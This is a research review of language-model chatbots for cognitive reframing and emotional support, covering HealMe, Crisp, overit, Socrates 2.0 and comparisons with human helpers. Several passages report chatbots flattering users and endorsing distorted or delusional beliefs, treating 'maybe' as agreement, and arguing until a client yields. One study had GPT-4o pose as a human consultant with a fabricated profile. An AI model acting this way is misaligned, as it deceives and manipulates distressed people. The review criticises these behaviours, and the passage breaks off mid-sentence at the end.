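The best recent alternative to overlap metrics is the 2026 scoring method from Zhou and colleagues, in which a language model rates each reframe on four qualities. When they replaced the scoring model with one from another company, the scores still ranked reframes much as people did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90 for the two replacements they tried. GPT-4o, one of the two best models on these scales, has no special training in reasoning, so a model evidently doesn't need that training to do the task well.

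Reasoning seemed more useful for identifying how a person explains an event. With three examples in the prompt, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters was right 80.3% of the time, about the same as the non-reasoning Gemma 3 with 12 billion (79.9%). But the two models differ in more than their reasoning. Every model that wrote reframes for the study dates from mid-2025 or earlier.

Chi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.6 is the closest evidence from a 2026 model, but it varied the model's role rather than its reasoning. A direct test would have a current model reframe the same thoughts with reasoning on and off, then ask the people who had those thoughts to compare the reframes without knowing which was which.

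## Reframing through conversation instead of a single rewrite

Most of the systems described so far give the person a finished reframe. In *HealMe*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) object that clients may hear this as "preaching or imposition" because they didn't reach the new view themselves. They also argue that direct advice can weaken a client's motivation and confidence. A conversation also lets the model ask the client for evidence, whereas the models trained on Socratic questions had to invent the client's answers.

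### Three rounds with a simulated client

Xiao and colleagues' system, HealMe, talks with the client for three rounds. In the first, it separates the situation from the thought and asks whether it has understood correctly. In the second, it asks the client to look for other ways of seeing the situation, for instance by imagining how they would comfort a friend. In the third, it acknowledges the client's effort and suggests a next step.

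To get training data, the team had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) play both client and therapist in conversations about 1,000 thoughts from PATTERNREFRAME, while people checked every round. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 900 of these conversations and used the other 100 to choose the best version. In 20 conversations, they told the simulated client to challenge the therapist and think of nothing positive.

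ChatGPT played the client in the main test too, this time with thoughts from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 dataset. Two psychologists, both coauthors of the paper, rated the conversations from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had played the therapist. HealMe's overall score was 2.13, compared with 1.75 for ordinary Llama 2 and 1.68 for ChatGLM3, a small Chinese model. The test set has 300 cases, but the psychologists may have rated only 20 conversations, because every published average is a multiple of 1/40, which would fit two ratings for each of 20 conversations. Their overall scores for the same training conversations also differed by almost a point on average, so HealMe's lead is uncertain.

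HealMe was also tested with the same client it was trained with, ChatGPT given the same instructions. ChatGPT was an easy client. In one conversation, it played a librarian who thinks the job makes them unattractive. When HealMe asked for counterexamples, the client listed their knowledge, their sense of responsibility and the calm of a library, and concluded that they had been overlooking these things. A person who really held this belief might not have been able to think of any counterexamples.

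The team also tried the models on six volunteers, two for each model, while two others waited in the therapy room without using a model. Volunteers rated 20 emotions from 1 to 5 before and after, on a standard questionnaire called PANAS. Ratings of negative emotions changed by an average of 41% with HealMe, 44% with ChatGLM3, 21% with Llama 2 and 10% in the waiting group. These percentages count changes in either direction, and the questionnaire covered feelings over the past week, most of which had passed before the conversation began. Xiao and colleagues treat the test mainly as a source of feedback. One HealMe user found it eye-opening that other people's hostility might come from their own moods, while a ChatGLM3 user compared that model to a search engine.

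### Putting the thought on trial

*Crisp* repeats the objection about preaching but also criticizes HealMe's fixed three rounds. People may resist, become upset or have several distorted beliefs, and a short script can't adapt to this. The team had GPT-4o write 22,063 longer conversations, about half in English and half in Chinese. It based them on 2,985 situations from Reddit and a Chinese mental health site. The conversations follow a procedure with four steps:

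1. The therapist explores the client's immediate thought and the assumptions behind it, then suggests up to three possible distortions. The client confirms one.
2. In the defence, the client gives facts that support the negative thought.
3. In the prosecution, the therapist helps the client find flaws in that evidence and facts that count against the thought.
4. In the verdict, GPT-4o decides whether the client's thinking has shifted. If it hasn't, the argument continues. If it has, GPT-4o checks for further distortions.

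The team then trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model. The models learned to label each sentence of a reply with a supportive strategy, such as reflecting feelings or offering a suggestion. Without these labels, the larger model's overall rating in English fell from 4.28 to 3.78 out of 5.

In one printed conversation, a real participant discusses a breakup with the model. The model suggested that they might be blaming themselves too much, treating the relationship as the only right path, or dwelling on small details. The participant answered that perhaps they really had been too immature. When the model asked what had caused the breakup, they said they were still a student and lacked the money and maturity their partner needed. The model praised this reflection as a sign of growth. The participant replied that this knowledge hurt more, and the model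 said that growth is gradual and that they now knew what to work on. By the end, the participant felt better and saw the loss as something they had to go through to become self-aware.

The participant did much of the thinking, which is the method's aim. But in the part of the conversation the paper prints, the model never asks how they know that immaturity ended the relationship. Its replies treat the self-blame as correct and give it a hopeful meaning. The paper leaves out some of the trial stage, where the model may have tested the belief.

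Ten volunteers in each language rated the models after conversations of at least 30 turns, and the 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched its teacher, GPT-4o. It scored 4.28 overall in English and 4.33 in Chinese, while GPT-4o, prompted to follow the same procedure, scored 4.22 and 4.30. When volunteers compared the two reply by reply in English, they preferred the smaller model 48.6% of the time and GPT-4o 46.1%.

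The team also randomly assigned 90 volunteers to talk in Chinese with either this model, GPT-4o, or Emohaa, a commercial chatbot that offers emotional support without restructuring. PANAS totals range from 10 to 50 each for positive and negative emotion.

| Chatbot | Positive emotion, before and after | Negative emotion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp model, 14 billion | 21.2 → 31.5 | 34.1 → 19.1 |
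| GPT-4o | 23.0 → 29.0 | 34.0 → 21.7 |
| Emohaa | 23.0 → 28.2 | 34.2 → 23.0 |

The Crisp model did significantly better than the other two on both scales. But negative emotion fell by 11.2 points with Emohaa, about three quarters of the 15-point fall with the Crisp model, so most of the relief didn't require restructuring. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the relief may not have required a chatbot either. The team also picked the 90 participants from 200 applicants based on their PANAS scores. If it favoured people with high negative scores, many would have improved somewhat anyway.

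### What professionals saw in the transcripts

User ratings can miss faults that a therapist would notice. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, 19 people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms, had 95 conversations with a GPT-4-based chatbot that five mental health professionals had helped design. Four other professionals reviewed the transcripts.

The reviewers agreed that the model followed the main steps of cognitive restructuring. They liked that it did so without announcing each step, and one said they would ask similar questions. The model asked for evidence on both sides of a thought and usually made people's feelings seem normal and understandable.

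Many of the chatbot's faults were small problems of wording. It sometimes supplied the evidence against a thought before the user had looked for any. It ended questions with "right?", and an anxious person may say yes just to please it. It praised answers as "great", which could leave users wondering what it would think of a worse one. When a user felt embarrassed, it called the experience "tough", which doesn't describe embarrassment.

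The chatbot also took "maybe" as agreement. One reviewer said that clients who say this often mean something closer to no, and another said they would stop there and explore the doubt. When a user gave one short, uninterested answer after another, the chatbot carried on with the exercise. These faults bring back the problem that conversation was meant to solve, because a user who says "maybe" to every suggestion still receives a ready-made reframe, one piece at a time.

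Newer models have related problems. *Steering the Compass* describes model counsellors that ask for evidence and a reframe in the same message, before the client has explained the thought. Others keep asking about things the client has already told them. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and GLM 5.2 write the therapist's next reply at each point in transcripts of real therapy. All three asked questions more often than the human therapists, sometimes when the client had already said enough to move on. They continued skill-building exercises that a human had started but hardly ever started one themselves.

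Baldo and colleagues point out that more human-like behaviour isn't necessarily better therapy. Their study also can't establish whether models challenge clients enough, because the five psychologists who labelled the transcripts agreed too little on what counted as a challenge (an agreement score of only 0.34).

### Comforting a person without confirming the thought

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "Everyone in the office thinks I'm careless." It might reply, "That sounds exhausting. You deserve colleagues who appreciate you." Or it might reply, "That sounds exhausting. What happened today that made you think so?" Both replies are kind, but the first treats the person's mind reading as fact.

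Training can favour replies that agree with an upset person. Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences between replies, which makes the preferred kind more likely. Upset people usually welcome agreement, and someone comparing two replies can't see how each would affect the person's beliefs a month later. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for well-being, argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse empathy with endorsement.

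Several sources report this behaviour. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) summarizes research on Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. Human commenters often pointed out the writer's share of the blame, whereas models of the GPT-4 generation tended to be supportive and not mention it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers much more extreme cases of agreement, which don't represent ordinary use. In those logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs.

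Users expressed serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the online discussions studied in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). One person described users who withdraw from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them the friends are the problem. Other users valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health.

Models can comfort people without agreeing with them. In the GPT-5.6 replies that Chi and colleagues analysed, soothing and endorsement were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Depending on the type, endorsement appeared in 19% to 40% of replies and reframing in 68% to 85%. People who were venting got more endorsement than people who asked for advice, even after adjustment for the topic and how upset they sounded.

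Clinicians draw the same distinction when they treat delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes the principle as validating a person's distress without validating the false belief. Psychiatrists ask what the person believes and how it affects them, but they question the belief only cautiously, because a direct challenge can make the person defensive and damage the relationship. A chatbot that immediately disputes every negative thought would ignore the advice to question cautiously. Menzel and colleagues take another approach in their breakup chatbot, which divides the work between two calls to a model.

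### When the thought is accurate

The professionals who reviewed the GPT-4 chatbot found that it also made the opposite mistake, sometimes challenging anger that seemed healthy, such as anger at someone who had treated the user badly. Anger can help a person recognize that they need to set a boundary. One reviewer said of the chatbot's positivity that "it doesn't undo the fact that these other people are being mean to me". Another worried about advice to talk things over with someone who might be physically abusive.

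HealMe's own showcase has this problem. The simulated client's close friend has died in a car accident, and the client feels, correctly, that they can do nothing to change what happened. HealMe still treats this as a thought to find alternatives to, and the client answers that every idea is a reminder of the friend's absence. HealMe then sensibly responds that grief takes time, but it calls the friend Lily, a name the client hasn't mentioned in the conversation. ChatGLM3's response is far worse because it prompts the client to imagine how things could have gone differently, including that "you could have done something different", which might give a grieving person a reason to feel guilty.

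Unlike the defence in a real trial, the client in the Crisp procedure can't win. The only verdicts are that the distortion is resolved or unresolved, and if it is unresolved, the argument continues. The conversations therefore teach a model to keep arguing until the client gives way. If a client has good evidence that a partner is cheating, for example, the procedure would need a third verdict, that the thought is accurate and the conversation should turn to what the client wants to do.

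Many negative thoughts contain no distortion, as Lin and colleagues found with sentences from a Chinese counselling site. Training models to agree less could make them dispute more of these thoughts. Chi and colleagues instead want models to match their agreement to the evidence. For a chatbot that hears only one side, this usually means taking a position only after asking what happened.

### What simulated clients can teach

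Researchers use synthetic conversations because privacy rules make real sessions hard to obtain. These conversations can teach a model the format of cognitive restructuring, including the order of the steps and asking questions before making suggestions. The Crisp model learned entirely from GPT-4o's writing, and human volunteers rated it well above its base model.

Simulated clients are less useful for learning how people react. *Feel the Difference?* used 76 real CBT sessions from public video sites and compared 58 of them with simulated CACTUS dialogues on similar problems. It scored words for how pleasant, intense and controlled they were. Emotional intensity varied far more in the real sessions. The most consistent differences in variability were between real and simulated counsellors, not clients.

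The paper also reports that the emotional course of synthetic sessions hardly resembled that of real ones. But real sessions hardly resembled each other either, so this alone doesn't show that the synthetic ones are unrealistic. Synthetic sessions were slightly more alike, which suggests that training on them exposes a model to less variety. The comparison is also limited because it is between written dialogue and speech, and because people who allow their therapy sessions to be published may not be typical clients.

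Developers have tried to make simulated clients more difficult. The instructions for Crisp tell the client to reject some suggestions, doubt the therapist and occasionally get angry. *ODRA* (2026) includes changing levels of client resistance in its synthetic CBT sessions. This gives models practice with disagreement, but a client who resists because of an instruction isn't reacting to a therapist's clumsy question or wrong guess. In Crisp, GPT-4o also decides when the client has changed their mind, so the training data can't show which arguments would persuade a person.

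More detailed training conversations aren't necessarily more realistic. In *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) extended HealMe's stages to include the client's facial expression. They paired negative thoughts at random with photographs of unrelated people, had GPT-4 write the conversations, and kept the 429 that passed checks such as whether the dialogue fitted the picture. A model trained on these conversations may learn to mention a sad face, but not how someone looks when they say "maybe" and mean no.

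Simulated clients can also distort a test. When Baldo and colleagues replaced the real transcripts with simulated patients, GPT-5.6 asked questions about half as often and reflected or validated about three times as often. The patients may not explain the whole change, because the real transcripts also included a human therapist's earlier replies, which the model could follow. Whatever the cause, a developer's picture of the model would depend heavily on which test they ran.

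The 76 transcripts from *Feel the Difference?* are public. They are too few to train a model, but researchers could use them to check whether simulated clients hesitate, change the subject or disagree as often as real ones.

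## How model-written reframes compare with those people write

Before language models could write a usable reframe, researchers collected reframes from strangers online. Most experiments since then have compared models with similar people: volunteers and paid online workers with a few minutes' training. Fewer have compared models with therapists, and those have found smaller differences between the two.

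### Panoply's trained strangers

Panoply was a website from the MIT Media Lab on which users reframed one another's thoughts. *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* (Morris, Schueller and Picard, 2015) describes how it worked and reports a randomized trial.

A Panoply user described a stressful situation in a sentence or two, then the negative thoughts that came with it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, screened each post. If it mentioned self-harm, the system withheld it and emailed the user links to mental health resources. Approved posts went to three sets of helpers, one to offer sympathy, one to label the cognitive distortions and one to write reframes. The helpers were paid workers and other Panoply users, and all first took a short lesson with a quiz. Other workers then checked the messages,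 but not the distortion labels. The median response took nine minutes, and the paid work cost about a dollar per user per week.

Users couldn't read the crowd's reframes until they had written one of their own, and the site encouraged them to practise on other people's posts.

In the trial, 217 people aged 18 to 35 opened an account either on Panoply or on a similar-looking site for expressive writing. People on the writing site described their problems in the same way but got no replies. This is a demanding comparison, because expressive writing can reduce depression by itself. The analysis covers the 166 people who answered the questionnaires again after three weeks.

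| Measure | Panoply (84 people) | Expressive writing (82 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, from 0 to 60 | 19.4 → 15.8 | 18.6 → 16.3 |
| Repetitive negative thinking | 46.8 → 42.4 | 48.2 → 44.2 |
| Use of reappraisal | 26.0 → 28.9 | 26.7 → 27.3 |
| Average time on the site | about 195 minutes | about 32 minutes |

Only the difference in reappraisal was statistically significant. Panoply's estimated advantage on depression was one point, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points better to 1.4 points worse. Panoply users also spent about six times as long on their site, which suggests the site was well designed but makes the small difference in depression less impressive.

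Morris and colleagues still conclude that Panoply brought "greater clinical benefits". Their best evidence is that its advantage over writing was larger for people who started with high depression scores and for people who seldom used reappraisal. The advantage was 5.5 points larger for the depressed participants than for the others. Across the whole group it was only about one point, so people with few symptoms probably did slightly better with writing.

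### What the helpers gained

The trial tested the whole site, so it can't show whether users benefited from receiving reframes or from writing them. Doré, Morris and colleagues (2017) investigated this question with the same data in *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions*. The average Panoply user in their analysis shared 3.3 problems and helped other people 18.3 times.

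Users who helped more, relative to how much they shared, had larger increases in reappraisal and larger falls in depression. How often users posted their own problems, and so received help, predicted neither change. Writing for others may therefore have taught reappraisal better than reading what others wrote.

However, users chose how much to help others, and the keenest might have improved anyway. Sending sympathy also predicted about as much improvement as writing reframes, which is odd if the benefit came from practising reframing. Doré and colleagues suggest that taking another person's perspective matters. Helpers who made more use of "you" and "your" had larger increases in their own use of reappraisal, and recipients rated messages with more of these words as more helpful.

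### Good and bad reframes from a crowd

In *Effective Strategies for Crowd-Powered Cognitive Reappraisal Systems*, Smith, Lane and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler app called Flip*Doubt. For a month, 13 graduate students entered negative thoughts, and three randomly chosen crowd workers reframed each one.

Writing for GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, Smith compares three reframes that one student received for the same thought. The first stated the opposite, a tactic the researchers call direct negation, and Smith describes it as "invalidating and frustrating". The second appealed to the student's agency and seemed truer but a little simplistic. The third, which the student rated highest, pointed to something good that would have been impossible without the struggle.

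Direct negation is much the same as sentiment transfer, so people make that mistake as well as models. But 13 students are too few to establish which tactics work, and Smith and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses. They also noticed a problem with the app. Students weren't always thinking negatively, and an app that accepts only negative thoughts can reinforce those thoughts or drive people away. Their suggestions for future systems include software that helps people write better replies to the students.

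### Koko's experiment with GPT-3

Morris tried something similar on a much larger scale. After Panoply, he co-founded Koko, a nonprofit service whose users ask one another for emotional support. On 6 January 2023 he announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help write about 30,000 messages to roughly 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, helpers could edit, send or reject each draft.

In the thread *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. But he also wrote that the support stopped working once people learned that a machine was involved, because "simulated empathy feels weird" (quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit).

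Critics objected that Koko had not asked people who were looking for help before experimenting on them. In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards reported for Ars Technica that many called this deeply unethical. Others pointed to the risk of testing an unproven technology on a live support service.

Morris called the dispute a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, that nobody chatted directly with GPT-3, and that the messages carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also believed the experiment was exempt from informed consent rules. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), he later said that users had known and consented, but that neither was necessary because they had accepted the standard user agreement.

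Accepting a user agreement is a weak form of consent to an experiment, especially for someone in distress. A note on the message is better, but the person sees it only after becoming part of the experiment.

In Morris's account, it's also unclear how recipients could have rated the messages highly before learning about GPT-3 if every message carried the note. Perhaps many overlooked it. The ratings don't measure GPT-3's writing alone, since helpers could fix or discard its weaker drafts. If Panoply users improved their skills by writing to others, helpers who only approve drafts may lose that benefit. Koko's ratings would not have detected the loss, because they came from the recipients.

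### GPT-4 against people with a short training

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 in four studies with 3,740 participants. In the first study, participants learned about reappraisal and then reframed short descriptions of situations involving sadness, anger or anxiety. Herderich, Li and Goldenberg give an example in *Data-driven classification of interpersonal reappraisals reveals eight distinct reappraisal strategies*: "My roommate laughed at my first attempt at cooking. I feel incompetent." One participant answered, "That was your first attempt and it's okay to make mistakes."

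Other participants, who had taken the same training, rated the reframes on seven-point scales without knowing that a model had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's reframes as more effective, empathetic and novel than those people wrote. In an early version of the research, the two sets did not differ significantly in how specific they were to the situation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can outperform humans at reframing negative situations, study finds*.

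Paid participants may hurry, so the researchers tested whether more effort would close the gap. They offered 404 people either no bonus or one of several bonuses, the largest worth 150% of the standard payment. People spent longer on their reframes when a bonus was available, but GPT-4's lead didn't shrink. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, attributes the gap to skill. That seems right for these participants, but they had only a short training session, so the result may not apply to therapists. GPT-4 also outscored most of the participants, but not all.

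As with PATTERNREFRAME, the situations were invented, so nobody who had lived through them could judge the reframes, and the ratings measure strangers' impressions. Style probably influences those ratings. *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary of the project, reports that people who used words typical of GPT-4 got better ratings than people who didn't. More complex language also predicted better ratings, but only weakly.

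In the most informative of the four studies, participants described an upsetting situation of their own to either a person or GPT-4, then rated the reframe they got back. GPT-4 did better here too. The participants knew all the facts of their situation, so they could tell whether the reframe fitted, though not whether it would help the next day.

University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports on five studies in which 1,233 participants read support messages written by other people or by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants found the models' messages more supportive in situations involving anger or fear, while messages from models and people worked equally well for sadness.

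The researchers also found that specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way to reframe the thought, improved how people felt whether a person or a model had written them. Human writers tended to suggest a walk or a cup of tea instead. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from making specific suggestions, which people could learn to do.

### Therapists as judges and as competitors

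In June 2023, two therapists from Britain's National Health Service tested GPT-4 and Bard, then Google's chatbot, for *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* (Hodson and Williamson, 2024). Each therapist wrote ten thoughts, one for each of ten distortions.

| Task | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Write an example whose distortion a therapist can name | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Name the distortion in a therapist's example | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
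| Reframe a therapist's example | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Both models did best at reframing. One therapist accepted all 20 of the reframes they saw, and the other accepted 15. The second therapist also noted that several "missed the point" because they improved the thought without showing any grasp of the distortion behind it. The stated criterion was whether a reframe addressed the distortion, but the published results count the reframes that a therapist considered an improvement, which is a much easier standard to meet. The study also included no human-written reframes, so it can't show whether models or people write better ones.

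Psychologists in the study by Zhan and colleagues rated guided models above human writers, but those writers were Reddit commenters and a doctoral student. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with practising therapists. Four Danish psychologists answered invented messages from patients in an online CBT programme for persistent physical symptoms, with up to 30 minutes for each reply. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, answered the same messages, and the team used its first attempt at each. Then 54 clinicians rated the replies to five of the messages from 1 to 5, without knowing which were the model's.

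Average scores for overall quality were nearly the same for the model (4.00) and the therapists (3.96). The therapists scored slightly higher for helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). Clinicians recognized 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's.

The clinicians' written comments were less even. They described the model's replies as polished but generic, with too much empathy and too little challenge, and some worried that this could reinforce a patient's avoidance. They found the therapists' replies untidy but more concrete and personal. Only 30 clinicians wrote comments, perhaps mainly those with complaints. Still, a patient who needs a push to try something frightening could be worse off with the more empathetic reply, even though it would score higher on a five-point empathy scale.

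The replies included advice and encouragement as well as new ways of thinking, so the ratings don't measure reframing alone. The therapists wrote in Danish, and a translator put their replies into English, which may have made them less fluent. A current model would probably write better than Llama 3.1, but five messages are too few to show how either would do with a wide range of patients.

### When people know that a model wrote it

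In the last of their four studies, Li and colleagues told participants when a reframe came from AI. This lowered the effectiveness ratings of GPT-4's reframes, but they were still rated higher than those of the human writers.

Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, tested the effect of the label in a conversation and measured anger as well as opinions. They asked 1,208 US employees to describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with an expert. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but some knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, while others believed they were talking to "Emily Carter", a consultant with a fabricated LinkedIn profile. In half the groups, GPT-4o also validated the person's feelings and claimed to share them. The table shows averages on seven-point scales.

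| What participants believed | Style | Success in regulating anger | Fall in anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | Reappraisal only | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| AI chatbot | With validation | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human expert | Reappraisal only | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Human expert | With validation | 4.30 | 1.49 |

Anger fell by about 0.3 points more when people believed they were talking to a human called Emily Carter, even though the same model wrote the replies. So the label seems to affect how people feel as well as how they rate the help. The true effect may be smaller, because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe their partner was human. If those people became suspicious because the replies seemed mechanical, excluding them removed some of the worst conversations from the human-labelled groups but not from the AI groups.

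Li and Shih recommend validation as a way to narrow the gap. Validation helped, but about equally under the chatbot and human expert labels. Anger fell 0.31 points more under the human expert label when both responses included validation, and 0.32 points more when neither did. A chatbot that validated matched the human expert only when the expert didn't validate.

The Manchester researchers, by contrast, found that adding or removing validation made no difference. They studied single messages that acknowledged a feeling, whereas Li and Shih's chatbot had instructions to say things like "I feel concerned too" and to use exclamation marks. Many participants in the Manchester studies also guessed correctly that a model had written a message, and this didn't reduce the benefit in the studies where models did better. But people who guess that a model wrote a message may be less certain of it than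 people who see an explicit label.

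## Trials that measured distress after the session

Most studies of reframing tools can't show whether relief lasts beyond the session or whether some of it would have come without help. Mental Health America's users, for example, rated their emotions again within the same short session, and all of them had used some version of the tool with a language model. In their 2026 trial of a breakup chatbot, Menzel and colleagues measured distress again after a week and after about a month, and about half of their 254 participants had no conversation.

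### One conversation about a breakup

The chatbot, called overit, is a phone app. In about 20 minutes, it tries to change what someone believes about the end of a relationship, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough". Users first fill in the Breakup Distress Scale, which has 16 questions and gives a total between 16 and 64. The model receives their answers, along with the time since the breakup and the former partner's first name. The conversation then has four phases:

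1. **Context gathering.** The model asks what happened and how the person feels, and looks for beliefs about themselves or the relationship.
2. **Belief exploration.** It has to identify at least one limiting belief and then explore the evidence for and against it.
3. **Counterfactual generation.** It asks "what if" questions and suggests other explanations for events that the person has interpreted negatively.
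4. **Integration and closure.** It asks what feels different now, then ends the conversation.

This order comes partly from ordinary cognitive restructuring and partly from memory reconsolidation theory. According to that theory, recalling a painful memory makes it changeable for a few hours. If the person has an experience during that time that contradicts what they learned from the memory, the memory may change.

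### One call to reply and one to check

Each time the user writes, the app makes two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In one call, the model writes the reply, using instructions for the current phase only. In the other, it reads the last three exchanges and checks for five milestones: the user has named a core belief, the conversation has challenged it, the user has seriously considered another interpretation, the user has put a new insight into words, and the conversation has reached a natural end. The user never sees the results of this check, but they affect the instructions for later replies.

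Menzel and colleagues separated the calls for two reasons. Models follow instructions less reliably as a prompt gets longer and more complicated. They also tend to validate users, so a model told in one prompt to comfort a user and challenge their beliefs often only comforts them.

The separation doesn't fully solve the second problem, because the call that writes the reply still has to be both kind and challenging during the middle phases. The conversation can't leave the second phase until the model has identified a belief, but otherwise it moves on mainly by the number of turns, up to a limit of 18, so it could reach the closing phase before the model has challenged the belief. The trial didn't include a single-prompt version, so it can't show whether the second call helped.

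### After a week and after a month

| | Chatbot | Survey only |
|---|---|---|
| Average distress at the start | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Average fall after 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 |
| Share with any fall after 7 days | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Average fall after about a month | 9.84 | 7.26 |

The gap after a week was 5.55 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the changes, about 8 points, gives an effect size of d = -0.70 among people who answered both questionnaires. The value is negative because distress fell. In their preregistered main analysis, Menzel and colleagues also used the starting scores of people who later dropped out, and estimated the benefit at 5.36 points (95% confidence interval 3.03 to 7.69).

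After an average of 36 days, the gap between the groups had shrunk to 2.58 points (d = -0.26). The chatbot users' distress had fallen slightly further, but the other group's had fallen more. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how distressed people eventually were. Even so, several weeks of milder distress would be worth a 20-minute conversation.

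The month's results don't show whether the chatbot changed memories or only people's interpretations of them, since restructuring can also have lasting effects. To test the theory, researchers would have to vary how soon people talk to the chatbot after recalling the breakup. One group would do so within the few hours when the memory is supposed to be changeable, and another would do so later. Lasting benefits in only the first group would support the theory.

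### How much the chatbot contributed

About a third of the participants (32.7%) didn't complete the one-week questionnaire. The dropout rates were similar in both groups, but the reasons may have differed. Some people may have left because the chatbot irritated them, which couldn't have happened in the control group because it didn't use one.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The chatbot group had 121 people, and 79 of them answered after a week. If the other 42 had improved only as much as the average person in the control group, the chatbot group's average fall would have been

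(79 × 9.23 + 42 × 3.68) / 121 = 7.3

and the gap would have been 3.6 points instead of 5.55. If those 42 people hadn't improved at all, the gap would have been about 2.3 points. Dropout could therefore explain a large part of the effect, but it would take very pessimistic assumptions to explain all of it.

A bigger problem is that the control group only filled in surveys, so the trial compares the chatbot with no help. Chatbot users also told their story, received sympathetic replies, spent time thinking about the breakup and had reason to expect an improvement. Any of these might have reduced their distress without a reframe. They also saw their distress converted into a "breakup recovery score" from 0 to 100, which might have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues point out that distress didn't rebound at one month, when the questionnaire no longer showed a score. They recommend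 a trial comparing the chatbot with a supportive one that doesn't challenge beliefs.

The participants' breakups had happened 17.8 months earlier on average, and almost a third of the participants were in a new relationship, so they weren't typical of people who have just been left. The time since the breakup varied widely, and some breakups were recent. Even so, the control group improved surprisingly fast for people whose breakups were, on average, so long ago. Its average score started about 20 points above the bottom of the scale and fell 7.26 points in 36 days. At that rate, it would have reached the bottom in little more than three months. Some of the fall probably came from answering the same questions again, or from thinking about the breakup because of the survey.

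Immediately after the session, 61.7% of chatbot users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group, who had only answered questions. People who reported an insight improved more, and in a statistical model these insights accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. But people who are already feeling better may be more likely to say they had an insight. One user concluded that they had been blaming themselves when in fact "I was failed by someone I trusted", which may be true, but the chatbot had heard only the user's account.

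The effect also seemed much larger for men. Their distress fell by 14.7 points with the chatbot and 3.3 without it, while women's fell by 7.4 with it and 3.8 without it. Only 21 men in the chatbot group completed the questionnaire after a week, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The paper contains no statement of competing interests. Menzel and colleagues did, however, design the chatbot that they tested.

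### Two studies without a control group

In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 adults four weeks of access to a tool that questions users about a belief in the style of a cognitive therapist. Like overit, the tool separates talking from checking, but it uses three copies of GPT-4o. One plays the therapist, a second supervises and suggests improvements to what the therapist says, and a third estimates how far the user's belief has changed. The user sees only the therapist's messages.

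Participants had an average of 6.7 conversations. After a month, they reported slightly fewer symptoms of depression, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress, with effects of 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. One person had stopped needing the tool for some thoughts because "this is what it's going to tell me anyway". They had learned to ask the questions themselves, as a therapist would hope.

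Other users found the questions repetitive. An earlier version sometimes asked for evidence that the user had just given, and the supervisor was meant to prevent this. Held and colleagues suspect the supervisor also contributes to the repetition, because it keeps returning the conversation to the original belief when users want to move on. Some users just wanted advice.

The second study, by Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), involved 100 technology employees. Its chatbot followed a list of 11 questions. The first seven covered the stressful situation, the most troubling thought, and the feelings and behaviour that followed from it. In the other four, the chatbot asked whether the trigger justified such a strong reaction, how seeing it as a challenge rather than a threat would help, what opportunities it might offer, and how this view could affect future reactions. Before sending each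 message, the model checked that its draft still fitted the current question.

Participants' stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, and they came to see stress as somewhat less harmful. They didn't feel significantly better able to cope. Automatic analysis of the conversations also found less stress and negativity towards the end, but this is weak evidence because the last questions asked people to write about opportunities. The survey recorded only people who finished, so the number who gave up is unknown.

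The employees' comments expose three conflicts that a designer would have to resolve:

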